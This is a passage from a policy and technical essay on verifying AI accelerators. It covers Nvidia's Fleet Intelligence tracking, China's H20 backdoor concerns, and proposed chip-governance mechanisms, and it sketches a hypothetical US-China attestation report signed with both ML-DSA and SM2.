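The integrity check works much like a TPM quote. According to Nvidia, the GPU measures its firmware and signs the result with a key whose certificate leads back to Nvidia. The program sends this evidence to an Nvidia server, which compares it with reference values Nvidia created when it built the firmware and returns a pass or fail. The checks run daily or on demand. Existing device attestation protocols, such as SPDM, can carry such reports.

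The crucial difference is who does the checking. A TPM's verifier can rely on several organisations, but with Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia is the chip maker, certification authority, software publisher and verifier. A customer in Beijing could read the program's source code but would still have to trust Nvidia that the GPU was genuine and its firmware sound.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software locates GPUs using data from the server and the delay in its communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software was optional when Nvidia announced it in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use it. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no date for the requirement. Martin reports that the service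 already monitored more than 100,000 GPUs.

The software's integrity checks work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. They do not cover the older Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and H200, the chips at the centre of Nvidia's trade with China.

### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese data centres, with performance low enough to meet American export limits. In July 2025, soon after Washington lifted a restriction on the chip's sale, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a backdoor, as PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* recounts. The regulator also demanded documents, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

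The regulator's notice of 31 July cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and American experts who had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It gave no technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia had been selling the H20 since 2024, so it cannot have designed the chip to comply with a bill introduced in May 2025, but the bill gave the regulator a plausible reason to ask about backdoors.

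David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, answered in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that Nvidia's GPUs had none of the three and never should. He cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip introduced by the US National Security Agency in 1993 that let the government obtain users' keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access destroyed users' confidence. Reber argued that a kill switch would likewise give hackers a single point of attack.

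This is a good argument against one remote command that works on every GPU. It is weaker against location reports, which cannot disable anything. Reber accepted optional software that the user controls, and he rejected the "find my phone" feature as a model for a GPU kill switch because it is that sort of software, not a hardware backdoor. Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for a neocloud that must install it to buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia can still truthfully say that the tracking is in software and that the GPU has no kill switch, but this is less reassuring to a customer who cannot refuse the software.

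A buyer also has no practical way to confirm the denial. Inspecting one chip would not rule out a hidden function in another, and the manufacturer can change the firmware after the sale. China had faced the same problem with TPMs and responded by requiring a domestic manufacturer.

China has also moved towards domestic accelerators. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Both stories relied on unnamed sources and described instructions that China had not published, so outsiders cannot check their exact scope. By December 2026 Washington still allowed H200 sales to China case by case, but Nvidia had stopped selling the chip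 there under licence, according to Faisal. Security may not have been China's only reason, because Chinese chip makers such as Huawei gain customers when companies avoid Nvidia, as Chinese TPM makers did after 2007.

No published Chinese rule seems to require SM2, SM3 or SM4 in accelerators as such. Accelerators mainly do computation, so they probably would not have met China's old "core function" test for cryptographic products. But the 2025 rules for critical infrastructure require certified cryptography. If a power company relied on signed reports from its GPUs as part of this cryptographic protection, the signatures would most likely have to use Chinese algorithms.

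### Proposals that would limit what a chip can do

Researchers have proposed going further than either the Chip Security Act or Fleet Intelligence. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, describes two designs. Under "offline licensing", a chip runs only while it holds a signed licence for a limited amount of use, and the owner must obtain another when it runs out. Under the "fixed set" design, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with certain other chips, so a buyer cannot combine many small purchases into a large cluster. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, also considers renewable licences.

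RAND intended both designs to support American export controls. From China's side, a licence that an American agency can refuse to renew is a delayed kill switch. The fixed set is less threatening because it doesn't require anyone to keep permission to intervene after the sale, but it still restricts what the buyer can build.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design meant to make limits acceptable to several parties. A separate processor monitors the data and instructions passing in and out of an accelerator, and an enclosure protects both from physical tampering. The processor can report that the chip has followed agreed rules, or block work that breaks them. For example, it could confirm how much computation went into training a model without revealing the model. Signed updates can change the rules, and an agreement could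 require several states to approve each update.

| Proposal | What it checks | Who receives reports | Can it limit use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Time to return a signed answer | Operator of the landmark server, and Commerce if the check fails | No |
| Fleet Intelligence | Firmware, workload, errors and location | The customer and Nvidia, with data available for US audits | No |
| Offline licensing | Validity of the licence and amount of use | No regular report needed, though the issuer knows which chips have licences | Yes |
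| Fixed set | Identity of connected chips | Nobody | Yes, by limiting cluster size |
| Flexible guarantees | Data and instructions entering and leaving the accelerator | Parties chosen by agreement | Yes |

Shared control would answer part of Reber's objection, because no single government or company could issue the command, but a design flaw would still be dangerous. A processor that can block forbidden work can also block permitted work, and an attacker who defeated it could disable many chips at once.

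States also need not rely only on a chip's own reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check each other's AI work. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. A state that distrusted Nvidia's firmware could compare the firmware's reports with those from a monitoring device it had inspected itself. Much of this equipment does not exist yet, and nobody has tested it against a determined state.

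### Which functions each government rejects

The two governments have commented on only some of these functions, and mostly when the other side would control them.

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and integrity reports | No known objection; Commerce could require reports of tampering | No known objection; Chinese standards specify such reports for computers |
| Location reports | Congress is considering them for exported chips but exempts chips at home | The Cyberspace Administration treats American tracking as a security risk |
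| Usage reports | Not part of the first-stage requirement | No specific position on reports under a shared agreement |
| Limits on operation | Not required by the Chip Security Act, but not ruled out under other laws | The Cyberspace Administration treats remote shutdown as a security risk |

China accepts some forms of control by a security chip. The Trusted Platform Control Module, which Chinese engineers designed for servers, can stop a machine from starting if its software fails a check. The American bill is no more consistent, since it would track accelerators abroad and exempt those at home. Each government mainly objects to a foreign party receiving a chip's reports or controlling whether it runs.

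Integrity reports are the least contested, because a report can confirm that firmware is unmodified without revealing where the chip is or letting anyone turn it off. Neither government has publicly proposed a common format for such reports from accelerators. Neither has taken a public position on limits that both governments would control, which Petrie and colleagues' design is meant to allow.

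## How a shared accelerator specification could follow the TPM 2.0 pattern

TPM 2.0 let the United States and China share one set of commands while each kept its own algorithms. A specification for reports from AI accelerators could have the same three layers: a common library, an open registry of algorithms, and profiles that make some of those algorithms compulsory. Nobody appears to have drafted one, but TPM 2.0 and the report formats that data-centre hardware already uses provide enough material to outline a hypothetical version. It would handle differences over algorithms well, but would do much less to settle who controls the chip or to show that the chip's reports are true.

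### The library, the registry and the profiles

The library would define the layout of a report and the meaning of every field. For example, it would specify whether a restart counter includes failed starts, since governments cannot compare restart counts if chip makers count them differently. It would also define device states, such as normal operation and debugging. An engineer with debugging access may be able to change a chip's memory, so a firmware digest reported in that state proves little about what the chip is running.

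The IETF, which writes internet standards, has already defined the Entity Attestation Token, a general format for signed statements about a device. Its fields include software measurements, a restart count, location and a debugging status with five possible values. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token* adapts this format to data-centre hardware, including accelerators. Devices can send reports over SPDM or another protocol, and each report must name the profile it follows. A shared library specification could start from these two documents.

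The registry would give a number to any algorithm with a complete published definition, the condition China met for TPM 2.0. The internet's domain name system has a similar list of the signature algorithms that protect its records. Engineers at CNNIC, which runs China's .cn domain, obtained number 17 on that list for SM2 with SM3, though support for it is optional. Zhang, Liu and colleagues caution in *SM2 Digital Signature Algorithm for DNSSEC* that the IETF has not analysed the algorithms, which may contain "either intended or unintended weaknesses". The TPM registry has a similar disclaimer.

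Each government would then write its own profile. An American profile might require SHA-384 and ML-DSA, and a Chinese one might require SM3 and SM2. An accelerator covered by an agreement between the two governments would have to meet both profiles. This requirement would improve on TPM 2.0, whose PC profile leaves the Chinese algorithms optional.

### One report with two signatures

Suppose a data centre in Shanghai runs American-designed accelerators under such an agreement. Each accelerator has a small security processor that measures the main chip's firmware and signs reports. A Chinese agency wants to confirm that nobody has altered the firmware since its engineers reviewed it. An American agency wants to confirm that this is a declared chip running agreed firmware. They check it as follows:

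1. Each agency sends the data centre a fresh 32-byte nonce, which the data centre passes to the accelerator.
2. The security processor has already hashed the firmware with SHA-384 and SM3 at startup. It puts both digests in a report with the device's identity and state, a restart counter and the two nonces.
3. It signs the whole report with ML-DSA and signs the same bytes again with SM2.
4. The data centre sends the report and both signatures to both agencies.

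A compact version of the report could have these fields, where each digest and signature includes a two-byte algorithm number:

| Field | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Format identifier | 2 |
| Device identity | 16 |
| Device state | 2 |
| Restart counter | 8 |
| SHA-384 firmware digest | 50 |
| SM3 firmware digest | 34 |
| American nonce | 32 |
| Chinese nonce | 32 |
| **Report to be signed** | **176** |
| ML-DSA-65 signature | 3,311 |
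| SM2 signature | 66 |
| **Total** | **3,553** |

ML-DSA-65 is the middle of three versions in NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard*. Its public keys take up 1,952 bytes, compared with 64 for SM2's, but the agencies need these keys and their certificates only once for each device.

China's digest, nonce and signature together add 132 bytes, less than 4 percent of the total. If 100,000 accelerators each reported once a day, they would send each agency about 355 megabytes a day, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection could carry in half a minute. A Chinese post-quantum signature as large as ML-DSA-65's would nearly double the report to 6,798 bytes, which is still trivial for a data centre.

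The hash lengths match the strength of the signature schemes. When someone signs a digest in place of a document, NIST calls for the digest to have at least twice as many bits as the signature scheme's strength. ML-DSA-65 is designed for 192 bits of strength, so it needs a digest of at least 384 bits. SM3's 256-bit digest suits SM2, which has a strength of about 128 bits. The same reasoning applies to a firmware digest inside a signed report.

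The library would also have to specify the values of SM2's identity string and ML-DSA's equivalent, a context string of up to 255 bytes. Reserving strings for these reports would stop anyone from passing off a signature made for another purpose as a report.

### What each agency checks

| Check | American agency | Chinese agency |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | ML-DSA | SM2 |
| Signing key | Certificate from an authority it accepts | Certificate from an authority it accepts |
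| Freshness | Its own nonce | Its own nonce |
| Firmware | SHA-384 digest of an approved version | SM3 digest of an approved version |
| Device state | Not open to debugging | Not open to debugging |
| Restart counter | No unexplained restarts | No unexplained restarts |

The two certified keys have a precedent in the endorsement key templates of the Trusted Computing Group, which cover both American curves and SM2.

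The restart counter makes the firmware digest more useful. If the American agency reads 41 on both Monday and Friday, the accelerator has not restarted between the readings, so it has started no other firmware in that time. If Friday's reading is 43, the accelerator has restarted twice and may have run different firmware between those restarts.

If one agency sends no nonce, its field can hold zeros and the other agency can still complete its check, so neither government could block the other's inspections by withholding its nonce. The agencies can also compare their copies to find out whether the accelerator sent them different responses.

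### If one algorithm is broken

Suppose someone discovers how to compute an SM2 private key from the public key. That person could sign any false report with SM2. The effect on an agency would depend on which signatures it requires:

| The agency's rule | If SM2 is broken | If ML-DSA is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Require SM2 | Accepts forgeries | Still protected |
| Require ML-DSA | Still protected | Accepts forgeries |
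| Require both | Still protected | Still protected |
| Accept either | Accepts forgeries | Accepts forgeries |

Requiring both signatures is the safest rule, because a forger would have to break both algorithms. Each agency would have to run the other country's algorithm on its own servers but would not have to trust it, because a weak second signature does not make the first easier to forge as long as the two keys are independent. The Trusted Computing Group similarly notes in its registry that products with several algorithms can stay useful when some of them weaken.

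The same applies to the hashes. If an attacker produced altered firmware with the same SM3 digest as the approved version, its SHA-384 digest would still differ. The Chinese agency would notice only if it checked both digests.

Once a large quantum computer could break SM2, the pair would be only as strong as ML-DSA. An eavesdropper can store encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later, but a forged signature works only while someone still trusts the key, as the IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026) explains. China could therefore keep using SM2 if it withdrew the keys before they could be broken. Archived reports would need separate protection, such as dated copies held by both agencies, because a forger could later produce an SM2 report with an old date.

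Replacing an algorithm in existing accelerators may be hard, as it is with TPMs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) relays a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that owners must replace the hardware if an algorithm built into it becomes obsolete. Designers can avoid this by running the algorithms in updatable firmware. But anyone who can install a new signature algorithm on the security processor can also install code that sends false reports about the main chip, so algorithm agility depends in practice on who controls the updates.

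### What the two states would have to decide together

Disagreement over algorithms is unusually easy to accommodate because an accelerator can use both countries' algorithms at once. Adding an SM2 signature does not change the American agency's check. The arrangement would fail only if one government banned the other's algorithms from the chip, which neither is known to have done for accelerators.

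Many other choices are mutually exclusive. An accelerator cannot keep running for one government and stop for the other. It can carry two digests of its firmware, but it runs only one version at a time, so if the American agency approves only version 8 and the Chinese agency approves only version 9, no accelerator can satisfy both.

| Question | Can each state decide separately? |
|---|---|
| Which algorithms to use | Yes, if neither bans the other's |
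| Which certificate authorities to trust | Yes |
| Which firmware to approve | No |
| What the chip reports | Only if neither bars a field the other requires |
| Who may limit or stop the chip | No |
| Who may change the security processor's firmware | No |

Separate profiles can accommodate a state that wants something extra, but not one that forbids what the other demands. For example, an American profile might require location reports while a Chinese profile might prohibit them.

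It would be a poor choice for the governments to leave such functions out of a joint profile but keep them in the library as options, though TPM 2.0 handles many disputed features this way. China's internet regulator has already treated American proposals for tracking as a reason to suspect existing chips, and an optional shutdown command in the library would give it a much stronger reason. A first version should therefore contain no such command.

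*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an international AI agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and technical mechanisms that check compliance. The paper covers only whether the mechanisms are technically feasible and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. TPM 2.0 had little need for rules or an institution to enforce them, because it placed no limits on what owners could compute. An accelerator agreement would need all three parts. The library can define the format of a report, but the governments would have to decide whether to treat an accelerator that stops responding as a malfunction or a violation.

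### Who may change the firmware

The security processor needs updates to fix flaws as well as to replace algorithms. It accepts only updates signed with an authorised key. TPM makers normally hold the signing keys for their own chips, but neither government is likely to accept a manufacturer from the other country as the only keyholder.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose requiring a group of major states, or blocs of states, to all sign each update. The factory would install their public keys in the security processor. To keep every chip on the current rules, each update would expire after a period such as three months, and the device would then lock down unless its owner had installed a newer one.

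It would also let any one of the signing states threaten to shut down every chip by refusing to sign. To limit this threat, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a majority of the states could extend the life of the current version. They acknowledge that some states might then secretly extend an old version for their own data centres while everyone else moved to stricter rules. Serial numbers in the signed updates might prevent this, but Aarne and Petrie leave the details to later research.

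These remedies work poorly when only two states sign. If an extension needs both signatures, either government can stop the chips by refusing to sign, and if it needs only one, either can keep its own chips on the old rules.

For chips that only send reports, the simplest option is to let updates last indefinitely. An accelerator with old firmware would keep working, but the agencies would see the old version in its digest and could raise this with its government. Aarne and Petrie warn that an owner could install an update, pass the check and then go back to the earlier version. The chip would therefore have to block earlier versions, and the restart counter would give some warning if that failed.

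Joint signing also creates a security problem. Each government's engineers would want to read an update before signing it, and an update that fixes a flaw usually reveals the flaw. Either government could then attack chips whose owners had not yet installed the fix. Requiring owners to install updates soon after signing would reduce this risk but not remove it.

There is little practical experience to draw on. Ansari examined a related proposal, in which several parties must cryptographically approve a large training run, and rated it speculative. No prototype exists, and designers have not settled how to manage the keys or what to do if one party does not respond.

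### Whether the report is true

In the Shanghai example, one security processor computes both digests and makes both signatures. If its designers built it to report approved firmware no matter what was running, both signatures on the false report would still be valid.

TPMs have the same weakness, but it matters more when the reports are evidence about a rival. It would also be worse for reports of how much computing a chip has done. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations and data traffic, but Ansari considers these counters a weak basis for checking an adversary. Firmware can access them, and their designers meant them for debugging.

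One reply is to publish the design. Petrie and colleagues want the security processor to be open source, and they point to OpenTitan and Caliptra, two existing open designs for security hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that it is probably much easier to create a separate security processor that both sides trust than a whole AI chip that both sides trust. This is plausible because reviewers would have far less circuitry to understand.

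Publishing the design may still not expose a carefully hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two public American encryption standards. They suggest that experts from the rival states review the design together and justify every choice, or create a new design jointly if suspicion remains. Even if the design were perfect, the states could not tell from it whether the factory had built the chips to match.

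Aarne and Petrie also propose putting two security processors in each device, built to the same specification but designed and made by different blocs. The device would lock down if their outputs differed. A country outside both blocs could trust the result as long as the blocs were not working together. They suggest that the added cost of the second processor might be tolerable if, for example, it raised overhead from 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent.

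This idea would fit the Shanghai example well. The American-made processor could sign with ML-DSA and the Chinese-made one with SM2, so the two signatures would come from circuits that different governments had reason to trust. Since the accelerator only sends reports, it would not have to stop if the two answers didn't match. The agencies could compare them and investigate.

However, both processors would still depend on the accelerator for their information. If the main chip showed them approved firmware while running something else, both would wrongly report that it was running the approved firmware. The two blocs would also need an enclosure that neither could open unnoticed. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc.

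Inspection could catch some of the remaining cheating. Aarne and Petrie would have representatives of each bloc watch production, send chips to randomly chosen testing facilities, and examine about one finished device in a thousand closely. If a fraction p of all devices goes to inspectors and n of them are compromised, the chance that the sample includes at least one compromised device is:

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

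If inspectors sample one device in a thousand, their chance of picking at least one compromised device is 63 percent when 1,000 are compromised, 95 percent when 3,000 are, and less than 10 percent when 100 are. They also have to recognise the alteration once they have the device. Sampling is therefore better suited to detecting a large hidden training cluster than a few altered chips, but Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

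### Whom the chip serves

A buyer who distrusts one TPM maker can choose another, and the TPM mainly serves its owner. A governance feature instead serves an outside party and may restrain the owner, who then has a reason to defeat it.

That changes the physical threat. The owner keeps the accelerators in its own building and, with government help, could take apart as many as it needed to find a weakness. Ansari argues that designers should aim to make tampering detectable by inspectors, as international nuclear inspectors do, rather than promise a chip nobody can break into. This makes the security processor easier to build, but inspectors must be allowed to visit and examine the accelerators.

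It also makes China's solution to the TPM problem much less useful. China required a domestic manufacturer because it was the buyer and needed to trust its own chips. In the Shanghai example, a Chinese-made security processor would reassure the Chinese agency but give the American agency more reason to doubt the processor's reports. A buyer benefits from having several manufacturers to choose from, but an inspector has to judge the chip the other side chose. Having several manufacturers would help the inspector mainly if the same device contained processors from both blocs.

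Germany's objection to TPM 2.0 may be a closer precedent than China's for objections to a shared AI chip specification. Germany wanted the owner alone to control the chip, but some governance features are meant to give outsiders control. Supporting national algorithms did not resolve Germany's objection, and it would not satisfy an owner who objects to the feature itself.

Petrie and colleagues reply that devices used only for verification would not give states any new coercive power. They are right that such devices would rule out coercion through a built-in shutdown function, but information can support coercion too. An American agency that learned which accelerators a Chinese company used could withhold spare parts or add the company to a sanctions list.

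Reciprocity is a better answer to Germany's objection. German owners gave up control to the manufacturer and got nothing in return. Under an agreement between the United States and China, each country would accept checks on its own accelerators in exchange for checks on the other's. Such an agreement could be worth making, but only if it also covered American chips used in the United States. The location checks now before Congress apply only to exports.

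### What a vote would cost, and how long the work would take

China's and Russia's votes for TPM 2.0 show that approving a voluntary standard commits a country to little. The United States and China could approve a library for accelerator reports and never require anyone to use it. Approval would still give chip makers a stable text to build to. Each government would give stronger evidence of agreement by writing a profile, testing chips against it and admitting the other's inspectors.

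Eight years passed between China's first TCM specification in December 2007 and the publication of TPM 2.0 as an international standard in December 2015. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip operation counting would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough accelerators have the feature. If that work began only after another eight-year standards process, the whole effort would take 13.5 to 16 years. Ansari also warns that governing AI through hardware becomes harder as more companies learn to make advanced chips.

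A second attempt should be faster because China has already published its algorithms, formats for device reports exist, and development can continue while the standards bodies work. Physical protection is likely to take longest. Petrie and colleagues report that no suitable standard exists for protecting AI chips against tampering, and think a very high level of security could take several years to reach.

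### Starting with identity and integrity

Identity and integrity reports are the best starting point because neither government is known to object to them and much of the technology is already on sale. The H100, for example, has keys fixed in the chip at manufacture, checks its firmware's signature at startup and can produce signed reports. Adding SM2 would probably require a new or separate security processor.

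These reports could also reveal roughly how far away an accelerator is, because the chip answers a nonce and an American agency could time the reply, as in a location check. The data centre can prevent this by collecting the nonces once a day and sending the reports an hour later, since a signal could reach anywhere on Earth and return in far less time. The agreement would have to allow the delay, and the United States would have to give up location checks on those accelerators or arrange them separately.

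The governments could begin with a few hundred accelerators in a third country. Petrie and colleagues suggest that even prototype quantities of hardware that several states can verify would allow useful exercises. Each side could try to make the other accept a false report, which would tell them more about the design than a favourable vote would. Before relying on the results, they would need at least:

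- a copy of the firmware that both agencies can read and hash, and a shared list of approved versions;
- certificates for both signing keys, and an understanding about whose security certification counts;
- the right to remove accelerators chosen at random and take them apart;
- a deadline for answering, and a procedure for accelerators that miss it.

Nvidia and other chip makers might resist the first condition because firmware contains trade secrets. Inspectors could read the code on a computer at the manufacturer's site and leave with only the digests. Some companies already let governments review source code in a similar way. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the code they read produces the firmware file they hash.

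Such a pilot would cover only accelerators that the governments had declared. A chip in a secret data centre would send no report, so finding it would require other evidence, such as chip sales records, electricity use and intelligence.
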